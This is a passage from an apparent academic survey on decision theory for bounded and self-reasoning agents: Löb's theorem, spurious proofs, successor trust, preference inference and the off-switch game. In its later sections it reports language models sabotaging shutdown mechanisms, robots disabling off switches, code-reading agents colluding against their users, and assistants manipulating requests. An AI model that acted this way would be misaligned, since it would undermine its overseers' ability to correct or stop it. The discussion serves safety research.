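All these tools assume that the designer has described the problem correctly, which is their hardest assumption to meet. Makarova and Abbas's algorithm needs the correct probability of every transition, and the others need a correct automaton or list of facts. The tools prove only what follows from that description. Their results hold for a limited agent if she follows the checked policy, but they don't show what she would choose by her own reasoning.

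### Ought implies can

Philosophers often hold that an agent ought to do only what she can do. Van Berkel and Lyon (2021), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, formalise ten versions of this principle and work out which ones imply which others, without choosing between them. Five of them show how much depends on the meaning of "can":

| Version | What must be true if agent i ought to bring about φ |
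|---|---|
| Actual possibility | ◇φ |
| Ability | ◇[i]φ |
| Violability | ◇(not φ) |
| Ability and opportunity | ◇[i]φ and ◇(not φ) |
| Control | ◇[i]φ and ◇[i](not φ) |

Horty's ought satisfies the ability version. The stronger versions can have strange results for safety. Suppose the new factory on the river can dump at most 80 grams a day. It can ensure that the fish survive by dumping 40 grams or less, but it can't ensure that they die, because the factory upstream might dump nothing. Under the control version, the new factory therefore has no obligation to protect the fish. Under the violability version, locking a valve so that it can't be opened would end the obligation to keep it closed.

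None of the ten versions mentions knowledge. The person betting on the hidden coin is able to win, so the ability version allows an obligation to win that she could meet only by luck. The 2021 logic rules this out for its belief-based ought, which implies ◇Kφ, meaning that she could act so as to know that φ. But this excuses people only when they lack information. The technician still ought to open a harmless valve, because the logic treats her as knowing the result of a calculation she has not done.

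If we require ◇X[i]φ instead, the technician has no obligation to open the valve until she has traced the wiring. This can excuse too much, since an agent could escape an obligation by refusing to think. Kelly, the hiker near the grizzly cub, could say that she never concluded she was in danger. A better requirement is that the agent has the time and ability to work out how to meet the obligation. This would excuse the technician but not Kelly. To apply it, we must estimate what each of them could have worked out, which the n-step model of reasoning did not specify.

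The principle also limits safety rules. The technician can follow the rule "Act only if you explicitly know that the action is safe" only if ◇X[i](no accident) is true whenever she has to choose. That formula is true if she has already worked out that she can safely shut down. If shutting down might also cause an accident, and she has no time to find out whether it would, the rule forbids every option. She still has to choose, so she needs to know which option is least likely to cause an accident.

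## Agents that reason about their own choices

To find the option least likely to cause an accident, an agent has to consider what would happen if it took each one. But it will take only one, and if it knows its own program and every logical consequence of what it knows, it can deduce which one. Logical omniscience is unrealistic, and for such an agent it can also lead to a contradiction.

### The Simplified Adversarial Offer

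Oesterheld and colleagues, whose agents learn by testing promises, show this with a choice they call the Simplified Adversarial Offer. An agent picks one of two options:

- a₀ pays 1/2 for certain.
- a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program, run on this very problem, picks a₀. Otherwise it pays 0.

A deterministic agent that knows its own program and is logically omniscient knows which option the program picks, and therefore the utility of each option.

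1. If the program picks a₀, then a₁ pays 1. The agent knows this, so it picks a₁.
2. If the program picks a₁, then a₁ pays 0. The agent knows this, so it picks a₀.

Either way, the agent picks the option that its program does not pick. This is impossible, so no agent can fit the standard model here.

The problem looks easy from the outside, because an agent that picks a₀ gets 1/2 and one that picks a₁ gets 0. A boundedly rational inductive agent that faces the offer repeatedly learns to pick a₀, because a₁ pays 0 whenever the agent tests it.

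Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which weights each outcome by its probability given the act, also seems to favour a₀. But if the agent is certain that it will pick a₀, it assigns probability 0 to picking a₁, so calculating the value of a₁ means dividing by zero. Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that this happens to any agent that calculates this way and knows what it will do.

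### The five-and-ten problem

Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that gets into trouble without being omniscient. It can take $5 or $10, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code and the rules of the game, and it searches for a long but limited time for a proof of a sentence of the form

"If I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y"

where x is greater than y. If it finds one, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. It seems that no such proof could exist, but if the search is long enough, the agent finds one and takes the $5.

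The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, can express claims about its own proofs, because we can encode proofs as numbers. Write □P for "P has a proof in Peano Arithmetic". Löb's theorem is:

If "□P → P" has a proof, then P has a proof.

"□P → P" means that if Peano Arithmetic can prove P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic can prove this statement only when it can prove P, though we might expect it to prove the statement for every P because we trust its proofs. Levine (2026) notes in *Math for AI safety* that when P is a contradiction, this is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent.

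Now let P be "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."

1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5, because 5 is greater than 0.
2. The agent gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, so the second half of P is also true.
4. So if P has a proof, P is true. This argument uses only simple facts about two short programs, so Peano Arithmetic can prove □P → P.
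5. By Löb's theorem, P has a proof.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

(Because the search is limited, the exact argument needs a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.)

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. P is true, but only because the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent has made no logical mistake, so thinking for longer won't help it.

We could instead have the agent act on the shortest proof that gives a payoff for each option. In this simple game, it would find the sensible proof first and take the $10. But spurious proofs can be short too, and they don't get much longer when the payoffs are harder to work out. If deriving the real payoffs took an hour, as tracing the wiring does for the technician, the shortest proof would probably be spurious.

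A spurious proof does not undermine a simple guarantee of safety. Suppose an automatic controller opens a valve only if it has proved "if I open the valve, there is no accident". If its axioms prove only truths, there is no accident when it opens the valve, because the "if" part is then true. Spurious proofs become dangerous when the controller has to compare two bad options, such as opening the valve, which would injure two people, and shutting down, which would injure one. A controller built like the agent above, with opening the valve in place of taking the $5, could find a spurious proof that shutting down would injure three people, and so open the valve.

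### Keeping the agent uncertain

One response is to ensure that the agent is never certain what it will do. A small chance of a hardware fault would prevent the division by zero, but it wouldn't make the agent's expectations sensible. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent always turns left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. It expects turning right to go badly, because a damaged agent would probably do other foolish things. It therefore keeps turning left, even if the road on the right is better.

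A stronger method makes the agent take every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. For example, it could take a different action whenever it becomes too sure of its choice. Over many similar choices, it would learn what each action leads to, but experimenting with a dangerous valve could cause accidents.

The agent also learns only what happens when it acts unpredictably. Suppose it applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The interviewer may still hire an agent that steals only on rare, random occasions, so the agent's experiments could teach it that stealing is profitable. But the interviewer would never hire an agent that stole as a matter of policy.

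*Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes a related dilemma for an agent that sees a proof of what it will do. An agent that accepts such proofs is vulnerable to spurious ones, while an agent that is ready to defy them faces the troll bridge problem. A troll will destroy a bridge under the agent if the agent crosses while its axioms are inconsistent. The axioms are consistent, so the bridge is safe. But the agent reasons that if it could prove that crossing leads to disaster, it would cross only because of a contradiction in its axioms, and the troll would then destroy the bridge. So if disaster is provable, crossing does lead to disaster. By Löb's theorem, the agent can then prove that crossing leads to disaster, so it never crosses.

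### Trusting a successor

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related obstacle for agents that build or become other agents. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) gives a simple version, in which an agent has a default action, such as doing nothing. A component that the agent doesn't fully trust can suggest another action, along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the suggested action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. If the agent's axioms prove only truths, the action it takes never has lower expected utility than the default.

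Now suppose the suggestion is to install a successor with the same design and axioms. The agent needs to prove that the successor will do at least as well as the default.

1. The successor will take either the default or some action for which it has a valid proof.
2. If it takes the default, it does no worse than the default.
3. If it takes another action a, then "a is at least as good as the default" has a proof. To conclude that a really is at least as good, the agent needs "if this has a proof, it is true".
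4. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will take, so it needs this for every action.
5. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that every possible action is at least as good as the default, which is almost never true.

The agent therefore can't approve even an exact copy of itself. It could avoid the problem by predicting and checking each of the successor's actions, but not if the successor is more intelligent, because an agent that could predict all of a more intelligent agent's actions would already be as intelligent. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) calls this the Vingean principle.

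The obstacle can make an agent turn down a good option. In *a simple model of the loebstacle*, each agent in a chain can quit for 0, explode for −10, or continue, which pays a small bonus and passes the same choice to the next agent. The best result is for everyone to continue. If the next agent will start by looking for a proof that exploding is worth more than −10, it will find one only if its axioms are inconsistent. The current agent can't prove that those axioms are consistent, so it can't rule out that the next agent will explode, and it quits. If every agent considers continuing first, Löb's theorem lets them prove that they will all continue. Whether the agents trust each other therefore depends on the order in which they consider their options.

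If an agent and its successor use the same axioms, adding an axiom that the successor's proofs are reliable would make those axioms inconsistent. Even informal trust of this kind can go wrong. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed but doesn't care when. It reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have a good argument that the button will still get pressed. So it waits, and it reasons the same way at every later step, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent with ordinary axioms can't justify waiting, so it presses the button at once.

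### Limiting what the agent trusts

An agent can trust a successor that uses weaker axioms. Suppose T₀ is standard set theory, and each later theory (T₁, T₂ and so on) adds to the previous one the claim that everything the previous one proves is true. An agent using T₇ can approve a successor using T₆, but after seven such steps the successor uses T₀, and the sequence has no weaker theory for the next successor to use.

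Fallenstein and Soares also describe an endless sequence of theories in which each can prove that the next one's results are true, so the agent can approve any number of rewrites. This works only for claims that something holds at every step, where a computer could check each step. The restriction suits safety better than open-ended goals, because "no accident ever happens" can take this form and "somebody eventually presses the button" can't.

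Another approach is to limit what the successor may do. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) suggests letting a second agent prove theorems but not act, or restricting which parts of its code a machine may rewrite. The first agent can then check each proof, so it doesn't have to trust the prover, but it must approve every action. Amin, in *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, similarly argues that each change a program makes to itself should come with a proof.

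*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) changes the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Its agents know only truths, but they don't always know whether they know something. This makes the rule "act only if you know that the action is safe" harder to follow, because an agent may not be able to tell whether it knows this.

Agents could also use probabilities instead of proofs. According to *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. But Fallenstein and Soares note that one probabilistic system, by Paul Christiano and colleagues, has almost the same procrastination paradox.

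Demski and colleagues ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would have no reason to modify itself. An agent that can choose a complete policy at the start, as in Savage's scheme, gains nothing by modifying itself as long as its payoffs depend only on what it does and not on how it is built. But no limited agent can choose a policy for every situation in advance.

An agent that makes one choice at a time may want to change itself. Suppose it chooses twice between a green and a red button, and forgets the first choice before making the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it has credence p that it presses green in the other round, pressing green is worth 10p and pressing red is worth 5(1 − p). It therefore presses red if p is below 1/3, although it would earn more if it modified itself to press green both times.

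Demski and colleagues prove that such an agent will not prefer to modify itself if several assumptions hold. One is that each modification changes only one other choice. Another is that the agent doesn't underestimate the value of its other choice, even though it doesn't know what that choice will be. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it, and accept that the assumption is too strong. The theorem shows only that the agent will keep its way of choosing, which may not be safe.

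### Are these cases artificial?

Oesterheld and colleagues themselves call the Simplified Adversarial Offer "extreme and unrealistic", and people have no trouble taking $10 instead of $5. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that an agent's proofs about the world are no more reliable than statistical calculations, because the proofs depend on arbitrary starting probabilities. MIRI accepts that real agents probably won't base all their behaviour on proofs, but defends proof-based agents as the best model available at the time for studying abstract reasoning about a successor.

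A defender of causal decision theory could say that the agent in the five-and-ten problem uses the wrong kind of "if". It should consider what each act would cause, and taking the $10 would cause it to have $10 even if it actually takes the $5. This is a good answer if the agent already has the right causal model. Demski and Garrabrant reply that we find the model easy to write down because we stand outside the problem and have already separated the agent from its surroundings. An agent inside the world can't observe what would follow from acts it never takes.

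Causal decision theory does not solve the omniscient agent's problem in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Suppose the agent treats its program's choice as fixed and has credence p that the program chooses a₀. Then a₁ is worth p, so the agent prefers a₁ if p is above 1/2 and a₀ if p is below 1/2. If p is 1/2, it can pick either without contradiction, but an omniscient agent that knows its own program must have a credence of 0 or 1.

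Causal decision theory can also recommend that an agent stop following it. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box that contains $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the agent to leave the open one. The agent's choice can't change what is in the boxes, so the theory recommends taking both. Before the prediction is made, though, it recommends that the agent change itself so that it will take only the closed box. Demski and colleagues treat this as a failure of consistency. A defender can answer that the predictor rewards irrational agents, but the theory would then still lead an agent to make itself irrational.

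### Programs that read each other

Games provide less artificial cases, because each player's best choice may depend on what the other player predicts it will do. If the players are programs, they may be able to read each other's code.

Levine describes FairBot, a program that plays a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma and cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that two FairBots cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, each program finds it and cooperates, so φ is true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem φ has a proof. Here the theorem gives both players a better result than mutual defection would, whereas it costs the other agent $5. If Peano Arithmetic proves only truths about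 these programs, FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

This FairBot may search forever. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), Andrew Critch studied a version that considers only proofs up to length k. Two copies cooperate if k is large enough, but Levine says that finding an explicit value for k is still an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues have since used the proof checker Lean to verify cooperation between programs of this kind.

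Programs can also simulate each other. For example, a program could cooperate 1% of the time without running its opponent's code, and otherwise run that code and copy the result. When two such programs meet, they start a chain of about 100 runs on average, which ends when one run cooperates and the others copy it. This makes the program slightly exploitable, since it cooperates 1% of the time even with an opponent that always defects. Levine also warns that AI agents able to read each other's code could collude undetected against the people they work for.

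A program that can read the test it has to pass creates a problem much like the Simplified Adversarial Offer. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Improvement Problem*, consider an automatic check that decides whether to accept an update to an agent. Suppose a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on a certain input and 0 otherwise, and the current program scores 0. The proposed update runs the check on itself, then outputs 0 if the check accepts it and 1 if the check rejects it. The check therefore either accepts an update that is no improvement or rejects one that is. No check that always finishes can accept every improvement and nothing else, and a check that makes random choices can't even keep its chance of error down to 1/3 in every case.

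A check can still be safe if it rejects every update it can't verify, but it will miss some improvements. Moser and colleagues show that a check can always find an improvement, if one exists, when there are finitely many updates to consider and each is scored over a limited running time. But a series of updates can raise this limited score at every step while the true score falls. For example, each new controller might run a plant more smoothly during an hour-long test but cause an accident sooner after the test ends.

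## Acting safely for people who make mistakes

Suppose an automatic assistant helps the technician run her plant, and its designers want it to do what she would want. The assistant sees her shut down the plant instead of opening a valve, although the wiring diagram implies that the valve is harmless. Under the standard model, the assistant assumes she knows this and concludes that she prefers a shutdown to a running plant. It may then shut the plant down for her. If she opens a harmful valve by mistake, the same model implies that she prefers accidents.

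### Inferring preferences from choices

The assistant uses revealed preference, which means inferring what people prefer from what they choose. Engineers use the same method in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that the behaviour would maximise. Chatbot developers use a related method, in which they ask people to choose between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict the choices.

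These methods usually allow for some mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common way of doing so, the noisy-choice model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the probability of choosing an option c grows exponentially with its expected utility:

P(c) is proportional to exp(β · EU(c)).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best option. If β is 1, she picks the better of two options 73% of the time when it is better by 1 unit and 99.3% of the time when it is better by 5 units. The model therefore predicts that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake.

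But people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a chess player falls for the same trap in ten games. An assistant considers two hypotheses: either she wants to win and the losing move is 1 unit worse for her than the alternative, or she wants to lose and it is 1 unit better. With β = 1, each loss is about 2.7 times as likely if she wants to lose. If the assistant starts out 99% sure that she wants to win, it will be more than 99% sure that she wants to lose after the tenth game.

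### A cost for information

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, derive the exponential formula from a cost of thinking. Before she deliberates, an agent would choose each option x with probability Q(x), perhaps out of habit. Deliberation changes these probabilities to P(x), and larger changes cost more. The best P maximises

the sum, over all options x, of P(x) · U(x) − (1/β) · P(x) · log(P(x)/Q(x)).

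The first term gives the expected utility. The second measures how far P has moved from Q, and 1/β is the price of each unit of information. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one option to another gains nothing, so U(x) − (1/β) · log(P(x)/Q(x)) must be the same for every option. It follows that

P(x) is proportional to Q(x) · exp(β · U(x)).

If the agent has no habits, so that Q is the same for every option, this is the noisy-choice model.

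The logarithm comes from treating deliberation as a random search. Ortega and colleagues assume that the effort depends only on the probability that a random draw is acceptable, and that narrowing the options in two stages takes the same total effort as narrowing them all at once. Under the formula, finding a one-in-a-million option takes only about 20 times as much effort as finding a one-in-two option, though it requires 500,000 times as many draws on average. The formula may therefore understate the effort of a hard search.

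The agent doesn't have to calculate the effort of deciding, so she avoids the regress of deciding how to decide. She runs out of time at a moment she can't predict, and to an observer her choice looks like a compromise between utility and effort.

An assistant that ignores people's habits can misjudge their preferences. Suppose a driver would take a familiar road 80% of the time if she didn't think about it, and a new road is better for her by 1 unit. With β = 1, she takes the new road only 40% of the time. An assistant that uses the ordinary noisy-choice model will conclude that she prefers the familiar road.

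### Separating goals from errors

An assistant might try to learn people's habits and biases along with their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that it can't do this from behaviour alone. They describe a person by a reward function, which represents her goals, and a planner, which turns any reward function into behaviour. The assistant sees only the behaviour. If someone always takes tea when she could have coffee, at least three accounts fit:

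| What she wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Tea | She takes what she wants most |
| Coffee | She takes what she wants least |
| Neither | She takes tea whatever she wants |

Under the first account, a helpful assistant should bring her tea, and under the second, coffee. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the assistant can predict everything she will do.

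Choosing the simplest account doesn't help either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any program that specifies a person's goals and planner also determines her behaviour, and a few more lines can turn that behaviour into an account like one of those in the table. These accounts are therefore almost as simple as the simplest possible one. Reversing both the goals and the planner in a sensible account also produces an opposite account that is about as simple. The proof requires a programming language that can express these steps briefly, as ordinary languages can.

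Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that sensible accounts are much longer than the simplest ones, because they have to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify the size of this effect and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

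The noisy-choice formula has the same ambiguity. If we reverse the signs of both β and the utilities, their product stays the same, and so do the predicted choices. We assume β is positive because we think people are trying, however badly, to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann call this kind of assumption normative. They think people must share many such assumptions, since people often agree about who has made a mistake.

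Later replies mostly look for better assumptions. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues suggested learning people's biases alongside their preferences, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that this still requires some limit on the errors people might make. They propose assuming that people use their limited time and memory sensibly, as in resource-rational analysis. Under this assumption, people are unlikely to work hard to find the worst option. It also lets an assistant learn from failed plans and give more weight to choices people have thought about for longer. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to implement. The technician's assistant, for instance, would need to know how long it takes her to trace the wiring to recognise her shutdown as a sensible precaution.

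### The off-switch game

An assistant can rely less on its own guesses by letting the person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot that maximises a person's utility would let her decide. The robot is unsure how much an act is worth to her. It can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the act and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

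If the person never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision is never worse for the robot than its other options, because she allows the act if it is good for her and stops it if it is bad. The robot learns from her decision whether the act is good, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information never lowers expected utility.

Now suppose that she misjudges the act with probability e. In an invented case, the act is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. The expected utilities are:

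Act at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Wait: 0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Waiting is better only while e is below 0.4, which is also how often the robot would be wrong if it acted at once. If the robot's credence that the act is good were 0.9, it would wait only for someone who was wrong less than 10% of the time. If it were certain, any chance that she would make a mistake would be a reason not to wait. Not waiting can be sensible. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

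Maximising expected utility can still make the robot less safe. At e = 0.5, acting at once is worth 2 and waiting is worth 1, so the robot acts. This doubles the chance of harm from 20% to 40%.

An overconfident robot is more dangerous. Suppose it is 99% sure that the act is good when the true probability is 60%, and the person is wrong 5% of the time. The robot acts at once, with a 40% chance of harm, though waiting would have reduced this to 2%. But making the robot as unsure as possible would leave it unable to tell which acts are worth proposing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that exaggerated uncertainty makes the robot less useful, especially when it has many options.

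Their game covers a single decision, and the robot can learn about the person's utility only from whether she switches it off. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn more, and then decide for itself.

### Do AI systems overestimate human rationality?

Researchers have tested how language models expect people to behave in a game called the beauty contest. Each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever is closest to some fraction of the average, such as two-thirds. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so a good guess is 33. If everyone reasons this way, a better guess is 22, and if everyone keeps going, the guesses fall to 0. The best guess therefore depends on how far the other players take this reasoning.

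*Strategizing with AI* (Dagaev, Paklina and Parshakov, 2024) uses this game to study models' strategic reasoning. Models often lose because they expect too much logic from human opponents, whether first-year students or experienced scientists (HSE University, *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*). The models tested included two versions of GPT-4o and one model each from the Claude, Gemini and Llama families (The Daily Star, *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*). These are older models, and their play in this game is weak evidence of how an assistant would interpret a technician's mistakes.

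A language model's own choices may also be a poor guide to people's. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models' decisions generally fit expected utility theory and do not replicate human decision-making. Developers who test an assistant with a language model in place of people may therefore see too few of the errors people make.

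In the invented case, overestimating people's rationality is the safer error. A robot that thinks e is 0.1 when it is really 0.5 waits when it should act, which lowers expected utility by 1 but halves the chance of harm. A robot that makes the opposite error acts when it should wait, which lowers expected utility by 3 and raises the chance of harm from 4% to 40%. But when an assistant is inferring people's goals, overestimating their rationality is the dangerous error, because the assistant then treats their mistakes as what they want.

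### Uncertainty, incomplete preferences and strict priorities

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) extends the off-switch game to a robot that learns a person's utilities from her choices. The paper proves that if the person sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will defer to her only if it is uncertain about her utilities. In 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned from 30 noisy choices, a robot that kept only its best estimate of her utilities never deferred. The paper concludes that designers should use methods that track uncertainty.

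Their second requirement concerns incomplete preferences. Suppose someone is choosing between two jobs:

| | Value of the income | Value of the free time |
|---|---|---|
| Job A | 10 | 4 |
| Job B | 4 | 10 |

She has no settled way to weigh income against free time. If a researcher makes her choose, she may give income slightly more weight on one day and slightly less on another, and switch between the jobs. A robot that assumes complete preferences will treat this as random error and have less reason to defer to her, although she has not made a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want to let people answer that two options are incomparable, and to have robots learn several utility functions for one person. They prove that in this version of the game, deferring to a rational person is never worse than the robot's other options.

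The third requirement is that people can shut the robot down. In 2025 experiments by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. Giving a robot a finite bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction fails when the tasks at stake are worth more than the bonus. If the bonus is 100 and each task is worth 3, the robot will obey when 33 tasks are at stake and resist when there are 34. An infinite bonus would leave the robot unable to distinguish a task worth 3 from a better one worth 5, because adding either number to infinity gives the same total.

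Benavoli and colleagues instead use a lexicographic utility, which ranks options by obedience first and by value for the task only to break ties. Such utilities are non-Archimedean, meaning no amount of the lesser good can make up for a loss of the greater one, so their approach drops the standard model's continuity axiom.

Strict priorities can be impractical when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that puts "do not kill" above everything might refuse to drive to fetch coffee. Benavoli and colleagues think shutdown is an easier case because the instruction is clear. But if the robot's actions affect the chance that a future shutdown will work, even a one-in-a-trillion difference would override its task. People can also order a shutdown by mistake, so the surrounding system has to make stopping safe, as a qualified pilot does when an autopilot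 switches off.

The word "requires" in their title is too strong for this last point. A large enough finite bonus works if the number of tasks has a known limit, and designers can also block disobedient actions without changing the robot's utilities.

### Preferences as a measure of value

Even if an assistant inferred someone's preferences perfectly, it might not identify her values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as health, honesty or beauty. If someone chose films for their artistry, a record of her choices doesn't include that reason, so an assistant may not be able to predict from it what she would think of a new film. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three stages: the person evaluates the options by each of her values, weighs those values against each other as far as she can, and chooses.

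They also object that expected utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, so someone could use it to pursue a cruel goal consistently. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as what makes a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. This could prevent an assistant from helping with a harmful request, but a system that can misunderstand people would still have to apply the standards.

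*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used some form of utility maximisation. It argues that this commits researchers to an economic theory in which values are individual, static and measurable.

The figures probably overstate how common the approach is. Smart and colleagues sampled papers that cite four influential works, most of them about training models on human feedback, a method that relies on preferences. Pairs of annotators agreed 84% of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation, but their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.365 out of 1. Researchers can also use a utility function as a tool without believing it fully describes what people value.

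The best defence of expected utility is that it is a useful approximation, and some of its critics partly agree. Armstrong and Mindermann call revealed preference "an often acceptable approximation". Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that utility functions are useful because they are compact. A list of someone's comparisons would be far longer and give little guidance about new choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think people are usually willing to trade off their values within a single task, so a utility function can work well there.

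The decision determines how accurate the approximation has to be. In the invented off-switch case, a robot that estimates e at 0.1 when it is 0.2 still makes the right choice, but an error of the same size near 0.4 could reverse the choice. A designer can test whether plausible errors in the model of the person would change what the robot does, and make the robot more cautious where they would.

### Preserving people's control

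An assistant that maximises the satisfaction of preferences may also try to change what people ask for. If it scores 9 for completing an easy request and 5 for a hard one, and adds up its scores over time, it has an incentive to persuade its user to make easy requests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving it complete preferences only over ways of carrying out the same series of requests. It would then have no preference between a future full of easy requests and one full of hard ones. This preferential gap removes the incentive to manipulate the user, but it doesn't forbid manipulation, because the assistant may still choose either future. They also say it is unclear how to build such preferences into large systems.

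A more direct standard is for the assistant to preserve people's agency, meaning their ability to form, revise and act on their own choices. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI system may be manipulating or overriding someone when it pushes her into situations where she chooses very badly by her own standards. Applying this test requires knowing her standards, which brings back the problem of separating goals from errors.

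The operators for ability and explicit knowledge give a test that does not depend on her goals. The assistant preserves the technician's control of the valve if, after it acts, both of these are true:

◇X[i](the valve is open)

◇X[i](the valve is closed)

She can then knowingly bring about either result. An assistant that locks the valve or hides the controls fails the test. But if opening the valve is harmful, an assistant that passes leaves her able to cause an accident, so preserving her control conflicts with guaranteeing safety.

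Helping her judge better can reduce the conflict. In the off-switch case with e = 0.5, the robot does better by acting without her. If explaining the proposed act lowered e to 0.2, the value of waiting would rise from 1 to 4, while acting at once would still be worth 2. The robot should then explain the act and let her decide, as long as the explanation lowered her utility by less than 2. The chance of harm would be 8%, compared with 40% if the robot acted at once.
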